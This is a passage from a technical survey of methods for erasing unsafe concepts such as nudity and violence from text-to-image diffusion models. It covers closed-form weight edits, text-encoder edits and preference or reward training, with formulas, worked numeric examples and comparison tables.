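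Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. A later study, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), gives a reason for caution about this claim. It distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy its knowledge of the concept. ESD's training target is a form of steering, so a model can meet it while retaining much of that knowledge.

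### Rewriting the matrices with a formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) eliminated the training in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Each of these matrices multiplies a text vector, or embedding, so the developer can choose the output for a given phrase and solve for a matrix that produces it.

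The developer draws up a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. For each embedding $c_i$ in $E$ there is a desired output $v_i^*$. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum penalises edited concepts that miss their new outputs, and the second penalises changes to the preserved ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

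$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

To erase an artist's style, the developer sets $v_i^*$ to the old matrix's output for a general word such as "art", and to erase nudity, to its output for an empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

A case with two-number embeddings shows what the formula does to concepts on neither list. Let "nudity" be (1, 0) and "mountain" (0, 1), and let $W_{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, which returns every embedding unchanged. To keep the numbers simple, the developer sends "nudity" to zero and preserves "mountain". Then

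$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Nudity" disappears and "mountain" stays as it was. But suppose a user asks for a swimsuit, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The new matrix turns it into (0, 0.6), so it loses everything it shared with nudity, including whatever was harmless. Adding "swimsuit" to the preservation list helps only in part:

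| Embedding | Before the edit | "Swimsuit" on neither list | "Swimsuit" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.32, 0) |
| Mountain | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 1) |
| Swimsuit | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.60) |

No matrix can meet all three requirements at once, so the formula spreads the error among them. About a third of "nudity" remains, "swimsuit" regains half of what it had lost, and "mountain" picks up a little of the nudity direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but the requirements for related concepts still conflict in this way.

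UCE also needs extra preservation terms, one for each coordinate axis, because the second bracket may otherwise have no inverse. These terms also weaken the edit. In the example with "swimsuit" on neither list, half of "nudity" remains if they have a weight of 1.

In the original tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE was more precise than ESD-u but weaker against nudity. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, without a preservation list, and used an image classifier to check the results. The table gives average percentages over the ten objects.

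| Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ESD-u | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | 2.6 | 79.8 |

On the I2P prompts, however, UCE reduced nudity by 49% and ESD-u by 64%. An object such as a French horn seldom appears unless the prompt names it, so an edit to the text pathway can remove it almost completely. Nudity often appears without being named, so changing the model's response to the word "nudity" has less effect. UCE changed harmless images less, with an LPIPS of 0.12 from the original model's images compared with 0.23 for ESD-u. The nudity percentages depend on the test set-up, and some of the same researchers had reported an 83% reduction for ESD-u earlier that year.

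### Erasing many concepts at once

Unsafe content covers many concepts, and a developer may want to remove artists' styles at the same time. UCE can handle long lists because each entry only adds a term to the sums, but image quality collapses when the list reaches several hundred artists. In one test, a single edit erased styles, evened out the gender balance in images of professions and reduced nudity by 58%.

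*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE as training a separate LoRA for each concept and then fusing them all into the model with a closed-form calculation. This allows MACE to erase up to 100 concepts together, but each one needs its own training run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that EMCID, which also combines training with closed-form editing, can make more than 1,000 edits.

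SPM instead trains a small module, called an adapter, for each concept and attaches it to the network. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) objects that anyone can detach adapters or LoRAs and get the original model back. The objection applies to modules that stay separate, but much less to MACE, which merges its LoRAs into the weights before release.

### Leaving the preserved concepts exactly as they were

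*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, proves that UCE must disturb a preserved concept whose embedding overlaps with the erased one, and that the disturbance grows with the overlap. UCE's formula gives the best compromise between its goals, but that compromise can still miss all of them. The swimsuit example shows this effect in the last column of the table above, where "nudity" moves by 0.68 and "swimsuit" also moves by 0.40.

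The method replaces the compromise with a strict rule. It writes the new matrix as $W_{\text{old}} + \Delta W$ and requires $\Delta W$ to map every preserved embedding to zero, so the edit does not change the preserved concepts' outputs. It computes $\Delta W$ using two projections.

The first projection computes a replacement $c^*$ for the erased concept's embedding $c$. The developer supplies a set of safe concepts, and $c^*$ is the part of $c$ that combinations of those concepts can reproduce. If "swimsuit" is the only safe concept in the two-number example, the replacement for "nudity" is (0.64, 0.48), a weaker version of "swimsuit".

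The second projection confines the edit to directions that no preserved concept uses. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, and let $z = U^T c$ be the part of the erased embedding that lies there. The smallest edit that sends $c$ to the output for its replacement is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_{\text{old}}\,(c^* - c)\,z^T U^T}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

With "swimsuit" as the only preserved concept, the example gives "nudity" the output (0.64, 0.48) and leaves "swimsuit" at exactly (0.8, 0.6). The guarantee covers only concepts on the preservation list, so "mountain", which is no longer on it, becomes (0.48, 0.36). If the developer preserves both "mountain" and "swimsuit", two-number embeddings have no free direction left, so no edit is possible. With a long preservation list, the method can therefore protect only the most important directions and accept small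 changes to the listed concepts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of object, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. FLUX is built on flow matching, so its network predicts the direction in which the image should move rather than predicting the noise. They left ESD out of the FLUX test because its training target consists of noise predictions. All figures are percentages averaged over the ten objects.

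| Model and measure | No erasure | ESD | UCE | Double projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: erased object recognised | 85.9 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: accuracy lost on other objects | – | 19.5 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| FLUX: erased object recognised | 90.6 | not tested | 23.9 | 1.0 |
| FLUX: accuracy lost on other objects | – | not tested | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The double projections did better than UCE on both measures and took about as long, 7.4 seconds against 7.2 on the same graphics card. ESD took 11.2 minutes. Golf balls account for much of UCE's average on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the classifier still recognised them in 56% of images after erasure. UCE's developers had reported 0.8% for golf balls in their test without a preservation list, so the different set-up may explain part of the gap.

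Preservation was imperfect because the rule protects a concept's embedding in isolation. In a real prompt, the text encoder adds information about each word's position and the words around it, so the matrix receives a slightly different vector. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues avoided the position problem by editing the embedding layers instead of the attention layers. The main experiments cover objects and artistic styles, which are easier to name than nudity or violence, so the gains may not fully carry over to those.

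### Sparse edits for larger models

Novello and Tonello found that closed-form editing loses much of its force on larger models. The key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor. They argue that UCE spreads tiny changes over all of these weights and that the changes are too weak to remove a concept. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective:

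$$\min_W \; L_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

No single formula solves this, so SPACE works in rounds. Each round takes a step that lowers UCE's objective, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. After 1,000 rounds, which take less than two minutes, 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights on SDXL-sized models are zero. The edited weights then take up about 70% less storage.

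On SDXL with I2P prompts, UCE cut the number of images with nudity from 61 to 37. RECE, which extends UCE by searching for prompts that bring the concept back and erasing those too, cut it to 23, and SPACE cut it to 16. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE cut the share of nude images from 67% to 39%, and RECE cut it to 18%. SPACE cut it to 21% at medium strength and 3% at its strongest setting.

The penalty applies to the weights and not only to the changes, so SPACE also shrinks weights that have nothing to do with the erased concept. This probably explains some of its side effects. When Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from SDXL with SPACE, the share of Picasso-style images that an automatic classifier recognised fell from 100% to 58%, compared with 98% after erasure with UCE. On Juggernaut-XL, a variant of SDXL, raising the penalty from 0.025 to 0.04 cut the number of images with nudity from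 48 to 19, but nearly tripled a measure of how far harmless images had drifted from the original model's.

### Editing the text encoder

Erasure methods can also intercept a concept before it reaches the denoising network. Earlier research had traced visual attributes to the first block of layers in CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts. Diff-QuickFix edits that block using a closed-form solution. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested Diff-QuickFix on nudity and also tried training the block to produce random output for prompts about nudity.

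| Edit to the first block | Unsafe images on 931 I2P prompts | CLIPScore on COCO | LPIPS on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81% | 0.310 | – |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 0.273 | 0.34 |
| Random output | 0.75% | 0.187 | 0.60 |

Random output removed nearly all of the nudity but ruined harmless images too. The first block handles basic features that many concepts share, and words combine into a full meaning only in later blocks. Lee and colleagues therefore separated the place where they measure the error from the place where they change the weights. Their method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), trains only the first block but judges the result by the output of the last one. For a prompt with $T$ tokens it minimises

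$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - a\,r_t \rVert^2$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's output for token $t$, $r_t$ is the vector that should replace it, and $a$ sets the strength. One version of HiRM uses random vectors for $r_t$. The other uses the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so the second version constructs a target for it. It compares the encoder's outputs for pairs of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". The method treats the difference as a nudity direction and subtracts it from the output for a prompt about nudity. The result should describe the same scene without the nudity.

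Lee and colleagues report that their method balances erasure and image quality better than earlier methods across styles, objects and nudity. The edited encoder also worked in FLUX without further training, so a developer could edit an encoder once and use it in several models that share that encoder. Combining the edited encoder with an edited denoising network made erasure more robust.

### What a name leaves out

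All of these methods use a name or a few phrases to locate the concept inside the model. Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes the model keeps concepts at least partly separate. The assumption is plausible for a French horn but less plausible for nudity, which, as Lee and colleagues note, often emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and the amount of bare skin. Developers of competing methods also make this criticism. Kil and colleagues, for example, object to treating violence as a single direction.

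Gandikota and colleagues tested their method, ESD, by erasing either the word "nudity" or SLD's full list of 20 unsafe terms, then measuring the probability of generating inappropriate images in all seven I2P categories.

| Category | No erasure | "Nudity" erased, $\eta = 1$ | "Nudity" erased, $\eta = 10$ | 20 terms erased, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
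| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Shocking images | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

At the lower strength, erasing "nudity" more than halved the rate for sexual content but reduced violence by only about 14%. The longer list brought violence down to 0.24 and shocking images to 0.16, so it removes much of what erasing "nudity" alone leaves behind. Greater strength also helped, but $\eta = 10$ reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 34%. SLD's Max preset had lower rates than each of these erased models in all seven categories.

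Erasing a concept by name can also leave part of it behind. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the crosses disappeared from the images but the buildings often stayed, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the images, down from 74%. Erasing "parachute" sometimes removed only the ribs of the canopy. If erasing "weapon" worked the same way, it might remove the most typical features of a gun and leave an object that people would still recognise as one.

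Erasure affects more than the exact words erased. In another test, Gandikota and colleagues erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the altered models drew it in 38 on average, so about half of the towers remained. Later methods such as TEA train against rewordings directly.

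## The case for training on preferences between safe and unsafe images

Preference training uses pairs of images to show which parts of a picture have to change, which a name like "nudity" does not show. A developer collects pairs that are as alike as possible, except that one image contains something unsafe and the other doesn't. Training then makes the safe image more likely and the unsafe one less likely. Because the two images are otherwise alike, the difference between them defines what the model should drop.

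Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, argue that words and single images are both poor ways to specify what a model should unlearn. A developer who removes "nudity" still has to deal with "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". Training on images targets the visual features, whatever words prompt them, but a single unsafe image is ambiguous. A model that only learns to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest may also lose the ability to draw women or forests. Adding a picture of the same woman dressed, in the same forest, shows that only the nudity should be removed.

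The safe image in each pair also shows the model an acceptable picture for the same request, so a user who asks for a naked woman in a forest can still get a woman in a forest. ESD's training target only steers the model away from the concept, and the model may put anything in its place.

Bram Wallace and nine co-workers introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 to make generated images match people's preferences more closely. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models.

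### From a choice between two images to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. Suppose every image $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number that is higher for better images. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the probability that someone prefers the safe image $x^+$ to the unsafe image $x^-$:

$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

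Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The trained model should produce images with high rewards without moving too far from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the original. Training therefore tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of images, $p_\theta$, has moved from the reference model's, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible distribution has a simple form:

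$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two images are equally likely at first, with rewards of 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the first becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the second, and with $\beta = 2$ only 2.7 times.

Older methods trained a separate network to estimate the reward. DPO avoids this by solving the last formula for $r(x)$:

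$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

The choice formula only needs the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z$ cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training and taking the negative logarithm of the probability gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)$$

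A diffusion model can't supply these probabilities directly, because it can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisy images. Diffusion-DPO therefore assigns the reward to whole sequences. It then replaces the loss with an upper bound, which the training program can estimate from one randomly chosen step by adding noise to the two finished images. At that step, the logarithm of the probability ratio reduces to a comparison of squared errors in the noise prediction (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-SDPO*). If the trained model's error is lower than the reference model's, training has made the image more likely.

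Let $E_\theta^+$ and $E_\theta^-$ be the trained model's squared errors on the noisy safe and unsafe images, and let $E_{\text{ref}}^+$ and $E_{\text{ref}}^-$ be the reference model's. With the constant factors absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(E_\theta^+ - E_{\text{ref}}^+) - (E_\theta^- - E_{\text{ref}}^-)\big]\Big)$$

(Park and colleagues print a plus sign before the last reference error, but their explanation of the formula has the correct minus.) The number inside $\sigma$ is the margin. It grows when the error on the safe image falls or the error on the unsafe image rises. The next table uses $\beta = 100$ and a reference error of 0.10 for each image.

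| Situation | Error on safe image | Error on unsafe image | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Safe image improves, unsafe one gets worse | 0.09 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Both images get worse | 0.12 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.018 |

In the second row, the safe image contributes −0.01 and the unsafe one 0.03. The difference is −0.04, and multiplying it by −100 gives the margin of 4.

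The loss also scales each pair's effect on the weights by $1 - \sigma(\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little further effect. With a larger $\beta$, smaller changes in the errors are enough to reach this point. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, errors of 0.099 and 0.103 already give a margin of 4, so the model nearly stops changing while it is still close to the original. With a very small $\beta$, the effect hardly weakens, and training amounts to lowering one error and raising the other without limit.

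### Damage that leaves the loss unchanged

In the third row of the table, the model has become worse at predicting the noise in both images. The loss is the same as in the second row because both errors are 0.03 higher, and the subtraction removes any change common to both.

This is why pairs protect shared content, but only partly. If the forest is identical in both pictures and the training program adds the same noise to both, the model's errors on the forest will be nearly equal and will mostly cancel. Training therefore doesn't push the model to make forests worse, but it also doesn't keep them intact if a change made to remove nudity happens to damage them.

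Fu and colleagues observed a similar problem when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on general preferences. The errors on both the preferred and the rejected images tended to rise during training, even as the margin grew, and image quality could deteriorate. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a related failure in models built on a diffusion transformer. Nothing limits how large the error on a rejected image can become, so a model can reduce the loss just by increasing that error, and its internal representations often collapse as a result. The report's remedy is to add loss terms, which it calls anchor losses.

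Fu and colleagues instead limit the influence of the rejected image. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected images, which are the directions in which those errors rise fastest. An ordinary step moves the model along $-g^+ + g^-$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, raising the error on the rejected image raises the other error too. The method therefore multiplies $g^-$ by a factor of at most

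$$\frac{\lVert g^+ \rVert^2}{g^+ \cdot g^-}$$

whenever the product in the denominator is positive. Take $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$. The ordinary step is $(1, 1)$, which raises the error on the preferred image. The limit is 1/2, which changes the step to $(0, 0.5)$. The error on the preferred image now stays the same, to a first approximation, while the error on the rejected one still rises. In practice the method computes the gradients at the model's output, which is much cheaper than computing them for every weight, and reduces the factor a little further as a precaution.

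The "safeguard" in the method's name refers to image quality, and Fu and colleagues did not design it to suppress unsafe content. Safety training may need such a limit even more than general preference training, because images that differ in only one trait are likely to produce similar gradients. The developers of the main safety methods have addressed the problem differently.

### Redrawing an unsafe image

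Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), a method from Park and colleagues, needs pairs of images that differ in only one trait. When the researchers replaced the unsafe word in a prompt with a safe one and generated a new image, other features often changed as well. They instead made the pairs with SDEdit, which partly destroys an image and then redraws it.

1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an unsafe image from the prompt "naked".
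2. The program adds noise to the image, up to three quarters of the way through the noise schedule.
3. The sampler removes the noise again, with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt.
4. NudeNet checks the pair. If the first image shows no nudity or the second one still does, the program generates it again.

The noised image keeps the coarse features of the original scene, and the last three quarters of the sampling process can add clothes. The safe images come from a negative prompt, so DUO in effect uses sampling-time guidance to produce its training data and then stores the result in the weights. The guidance and the detector therefore limit the quality of the pairs. NudeNet also scored the finished model, which may make the nudity results look somewhat better than they are.

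Violence was harder to define, so Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror. They generated 64 unsafe images for each category and trained a separate LoRA on each set, then merged the four. The safe counterpart of "a man, bleeding" was "a man, in comfort", and that of "a man, with a gun" was "a man, with peace". These are less exact opposites than "naked" and "dressed", so the image pairs probably differ in more than the unsafe trait. Training was also less stable than for nudity, and the balance between suppressing violence and preserving other images was more sensitive to $\beta$.

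Like ESD-u, DUO leaves the cross-attention layers untrained, so the change to the model depends less on particular words. But ESD's training still relies on a text prompt, whereas DUO's loss contains only images and noise. Park and colleagues report that close to 90% or more of the adversarial prompts for nudity failed against models trained with DUO.

The researchers found in early experiments that the KL term built into DPO did not preserve the model's other abilities well enough. They therefore added a second term to the loss:

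$$L_{\text{prior}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, the starting point of every generated image. The term keeps the trained model's first prediction close to the original model's. Because pure noise contains no trace of an unsafe picture, the term can do this without interfering with the removal of nudity. The noisy images at later steps do contain such traces, so applying the term there could also preserve the model's ability to generate nudity.

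At a low $\beta$, images from ordinary COCO captions became unrecognisable without this term but remained plausible with it. The share of attacks that failed was about the same in both cases. The extra term thus does some of what the shared content of the pairs was supposed to do.

Park and colleagues tested values of $\beta$ from 100 to 2,000. Lower values suppressed more unsafe content but also changed harmless images more. For nudity, they recommend 500 against attackers who can only submit prompts and 250 against attackers who have the model's weights. As they raised $\beta$, they reduced the learning rate proportionally, because $\beta$ multiplies the size of the first updates.

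The researchers trained models on between 1 and 1,024 pairs and attacked them with Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts whose text vectors resemble those of unsafe prompts. Adding pairs clearly helped up to 64 and made little difference beyond that. A single well-defined concept therefore does not require a large collection of harmful images, and one developer could check 64 pairs by eye in an afternoon. However, the test covered only nudity, where the pairs look much alike. A category such as harassment includes far more varied scenes and may need more examples.

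The method can also affect harmless subjects that look too much like the forbidden one. Park and colleagues suggest adding pairs that include such subjects, but they did not test this. These pairs would serve the same purpose as UCE's preservation list, but a developer could show the model a borderline case without having to name it.

### Pairs for hundreds of concepts

DUO covers nudity and four kinds of violent images. AlignGuard, which Liu and colleagues first called SafetyDPO, applies preference training to all 723 harmful concepts in CoProV2. For each concept, a language model writes captions describing unsafe scenes, each at most 15 words long. It then rewrites each caption to remove the harmful content, and the image generator draws both versions. The training set has 15,690 of these pairs, and the test set has the remaining 8,000.

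These pairs are less closely matched than DUO's. Liu and colleagues aimed for minimal differences, but in the rewriting step they asked for a "very positive statement" and even accepted the opposite of the original sentence. They also generated the two images from separate prompts, a procedure Park and colleagues rejected because it changed unrelated features. This may matter less for AlignGuard because it has so many pairs. Accidental differences, such as a new background, vary from pair to pair, while the safe image in every pair lacks the harmful content. Neither team compared the two kinds of pair using the same number of each, so this explanation is untested.

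AlignGuard uses each pair twice. Write $x^S$ and $x^U$ for the safe and unsafe images, $p^S$ and $p^U$ for their prompts, and $L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{preferred}, \text{rejected}, \text{prompt})$ for the Diffusion-DPO loss. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

The first term trains the model to produce the safe image when given the unsafe prompt. On its own, this term rewards the model for not drawing what the prompt describes, which could weaken its response to prompts in general. The second term trains the model to produce the same safe image when given the safe prompt, which matches it. For example, if the unsafe prompt describes a knife attack in a kitchen and the safe one describes a family cooking there, the first term discourages the model from drawing the attack, while the second helps it remain able to draw a family cooking when asked.

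Liu and colleagues also tested whether the preferred image has to be a safe version of the same scene. Language models usually learn to refuse harmful requests, and the closest equivalents in pictures are a blank image or a warning. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a black image as the preferred answer to unsafe prompts, and then with a warning sign placed on top of the unsafe image. The table also shows the effect of leaving out the second loss term.

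| Preferred image | IP | FID on COCO | CLIPScore on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign over the unsafe image | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image, first term only | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Paired safe image, both terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

This is the most direct evidence for the central argument. A black image differs from the unsafe one in every respect, so the model can't learn from the pair which features to keep, and the quality of harmless images suffered most. With the warning sign, whatever the sign leaves uncovered is the same in both images. Training therefore does little to stop the model from drawing it, which may explain why more unsafe content remained. The paired safe image cut the IP to less than half of what either alternative achieved, but the warning sign left harmless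 images slightly closer to their original quality.

Adding the second loss term improved the FID and CLIPScore, as intended, and also lowered the IP from 0.16 to 0.07. Perhaps the model can separate safe from unsafe content more precisely when it is trained on the same two images with both prompts.

The amount of data had a less consistent effect. With 10%, 25% and 50% of the training pairs, the IP was 0.10, 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the full set. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that more data helps, but the model trained on the smallest set suppressed more unsafe content than those trained on the two middle ones. The difference in CLIPScore was clearer, at about 27 for all three smaller sets and 32.32 for the full one. For a broad range of concepts, then, a large dataset seems to matter mainly for keeping the model responsive to harmless prompts.

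Training also lowered the IP from 0.41 to 0.06 on 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that were not in the CoProV2 training data. This supports the idea that training on images teaches the model visual traits that recur under many names, although a language model probably wrote these prompts in much the same style as the training prompts.

### One LoRA for each kind of harm

Whether an object is harmful often depends on the scene. Liu and colleagues point out that a knife is safe in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. They suspected that a single LoRA could not learn all these distinctions at once, so they trained one for each of the seven categories.

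The results support training a separate LoRA for each category and then merging them. After merging, the IP was between 0.04 and 0.09 in every category, compared with between 0.16 and 0.22 for a single LoRA trained on all the data. The separate LoRAs did not affect only their own categories, though. The one trained on hate lowered the IP for sexual content to 0.11, further than the one trained on sexual content, which lowered it to 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in scenes of both violence and self-harm.

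Simply loading seven LoRAs together can cause interference, because they all change the same layers. AlignGuard merges them with a procedure its developers call Co-Merge:

1. The program takes 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, and runs them through the model with one LoRA loaded at a time.
2. For each neuron in the LoRA, it records which of the seven versions responds most strongly to each prompt.
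3. The merged LoRA copies that neuron from the version that came first most often.

Suppose the violence LoRA has the strongest response at one neuron for 55 of the 100 prompts, the sexual-content LoRA for 30 and the hate LoRA for 15. The merged LoRA then takes that neuron's weights from the violence LoRA and discards those from the other six. This avoids averaging conflicting updates.

Averaging the weights suppressed unsafe content less well than Co-Merge. Its IP was 0.14, twice as high, though its FID and CLIPScore were slightly better. TIES, which resolves conflicts between updates before combining them, came closer to Co-Merge with an IP of 0.09 but reduced the CLIPScore to 28.85. The number of prompts hardly mattered, since using ten gave an IP of 0.08.

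Larger LoRAs suppressed more unsafe content but also degraded image quality more. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 reduced the IP from 0.07 to 0.03 but increased the FID from 70.96 to 77.67. Preference training thus has the same kind of trade-off as the strength settings of SLD and ESD.

### Weighing safety against other preferences

In AlignGuard's data, the safe image always wins, however good or bad it looks. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a model trained only on safety loses quality elsewhere. Their method, SC-DPO, puts safety and general preference into one score:

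$$R_\lambda(T, I) = R(T, I) - \lambda\, C(I)$$

The first part, $R(T, I)$, rates how good the image $I$ looks and how well it fits the text $T$. Ruan and colleagues compute it with PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The safety cost $C(I)$ is higher for more harmful images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In each pair, the image with the higher combined score becomes the preferred one, and training continues with the Diffusion-DPO loss.

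Suppose an unsafe image has a preference score of 21.0 and a safety cost of 6, while its safe counterpart scores 20.4 with a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the combined scores are 20.70 and 20.35, so the unsafe image still ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.15$, they are 20.10 and 20.25, so the safe image ranks higher. The loss uses only the order of the two images, so changing $\lambda$ affects training only when it reverses the order of a pair.

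The cost comes from a separate model, made up of a frozen CLIP image encoder and a small trainable layer. Ruan and colleagues trained it on 80,000 pairs of images. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled which images were harmful and which of each pair was worse. They also added a term that keeps the costs of harmless images close to their average, because otherwise small, meaningless differences in cost could outweigh people's preferences when both images are safe.

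The training data also mix the two goals. Of 10,000 pairs, 7,000 belong to harmful prompts and 3,000 are pairs of safe images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated pictures. For the harmful prompts, SDXL generates the unsafe image and then modifies it according to a safe rewording of the prompt. This is close to DUO's procedure and keeps more of the original scene than generating a second image from scratch. When a pair's loss falls at less than a fifth of the average rate, the training program adds altered copies of that pair, for example sharpened or with shifted colours.

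The weight $\lambda$ had the expected effect:

| Weight of the safety cost | IP on I2P | CLIPScore on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.260 | 26.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.221 | 26.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.215 | 25.97 |

Most of the gain came from the first increase, and most of the loss in CLIPScore from the second. Ruan and colleagues chose 0.15. They explain that with a high enough weight, the safe image is preferred in every pair and SC-DPO becomes the same as AlignGuard's approach. In their own tests, SC-DPO suppressed more sexual content than AlignGuard and produced images that scored higher on predicted human preference. Part of the difference in preference scores may come from the 3,000 ordinary pairs, which AlignGuard's training data did not include, and from using PickScore both to label the training pairs and to grade the results.

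Letting quality compete with safety also risks training the model to generate unsafe images. The formula labels an unsafe image as preferred if it is attractive enough and its estimated cost is low, which can happen when the cost model makes an error. AlignGuard's fixed rule goes wrong only when the supposedly safe image is unsafe.

### Rewards in place of pairs

All of these methods learn from images that exist before training begins. As the model changes, the fixed pairs may no longer resemble what it would generate. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new images that the model generates throughout training. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on a safety direction in CLIP's vector space.

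*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) uses reinforcement learning for concept erasure and needs no image pairs. It starts from the prompts "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic", and the model generates 32 images in each round. A classifier scores each image for neutral content and for pornography, and the safety reward is the neutral score minus twice the pornography score. An image with a neutral score of 0.90 and a pornography score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.80, while one with scores of 0.20 and 0.70 gets −1.20.

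A model trained on this reward alone could produce arbitrary harmless pictures, so ForceForget adds an alignment reward. A captioning model describes each generated image, and a filter deletes sexual words from the description, so "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then measures how well the image matches the cleaned caption and the fixed phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth". The cleaned caption serves the same purpose as the safe image in a preference pair, since it describes what should remain once the nudity is gone.

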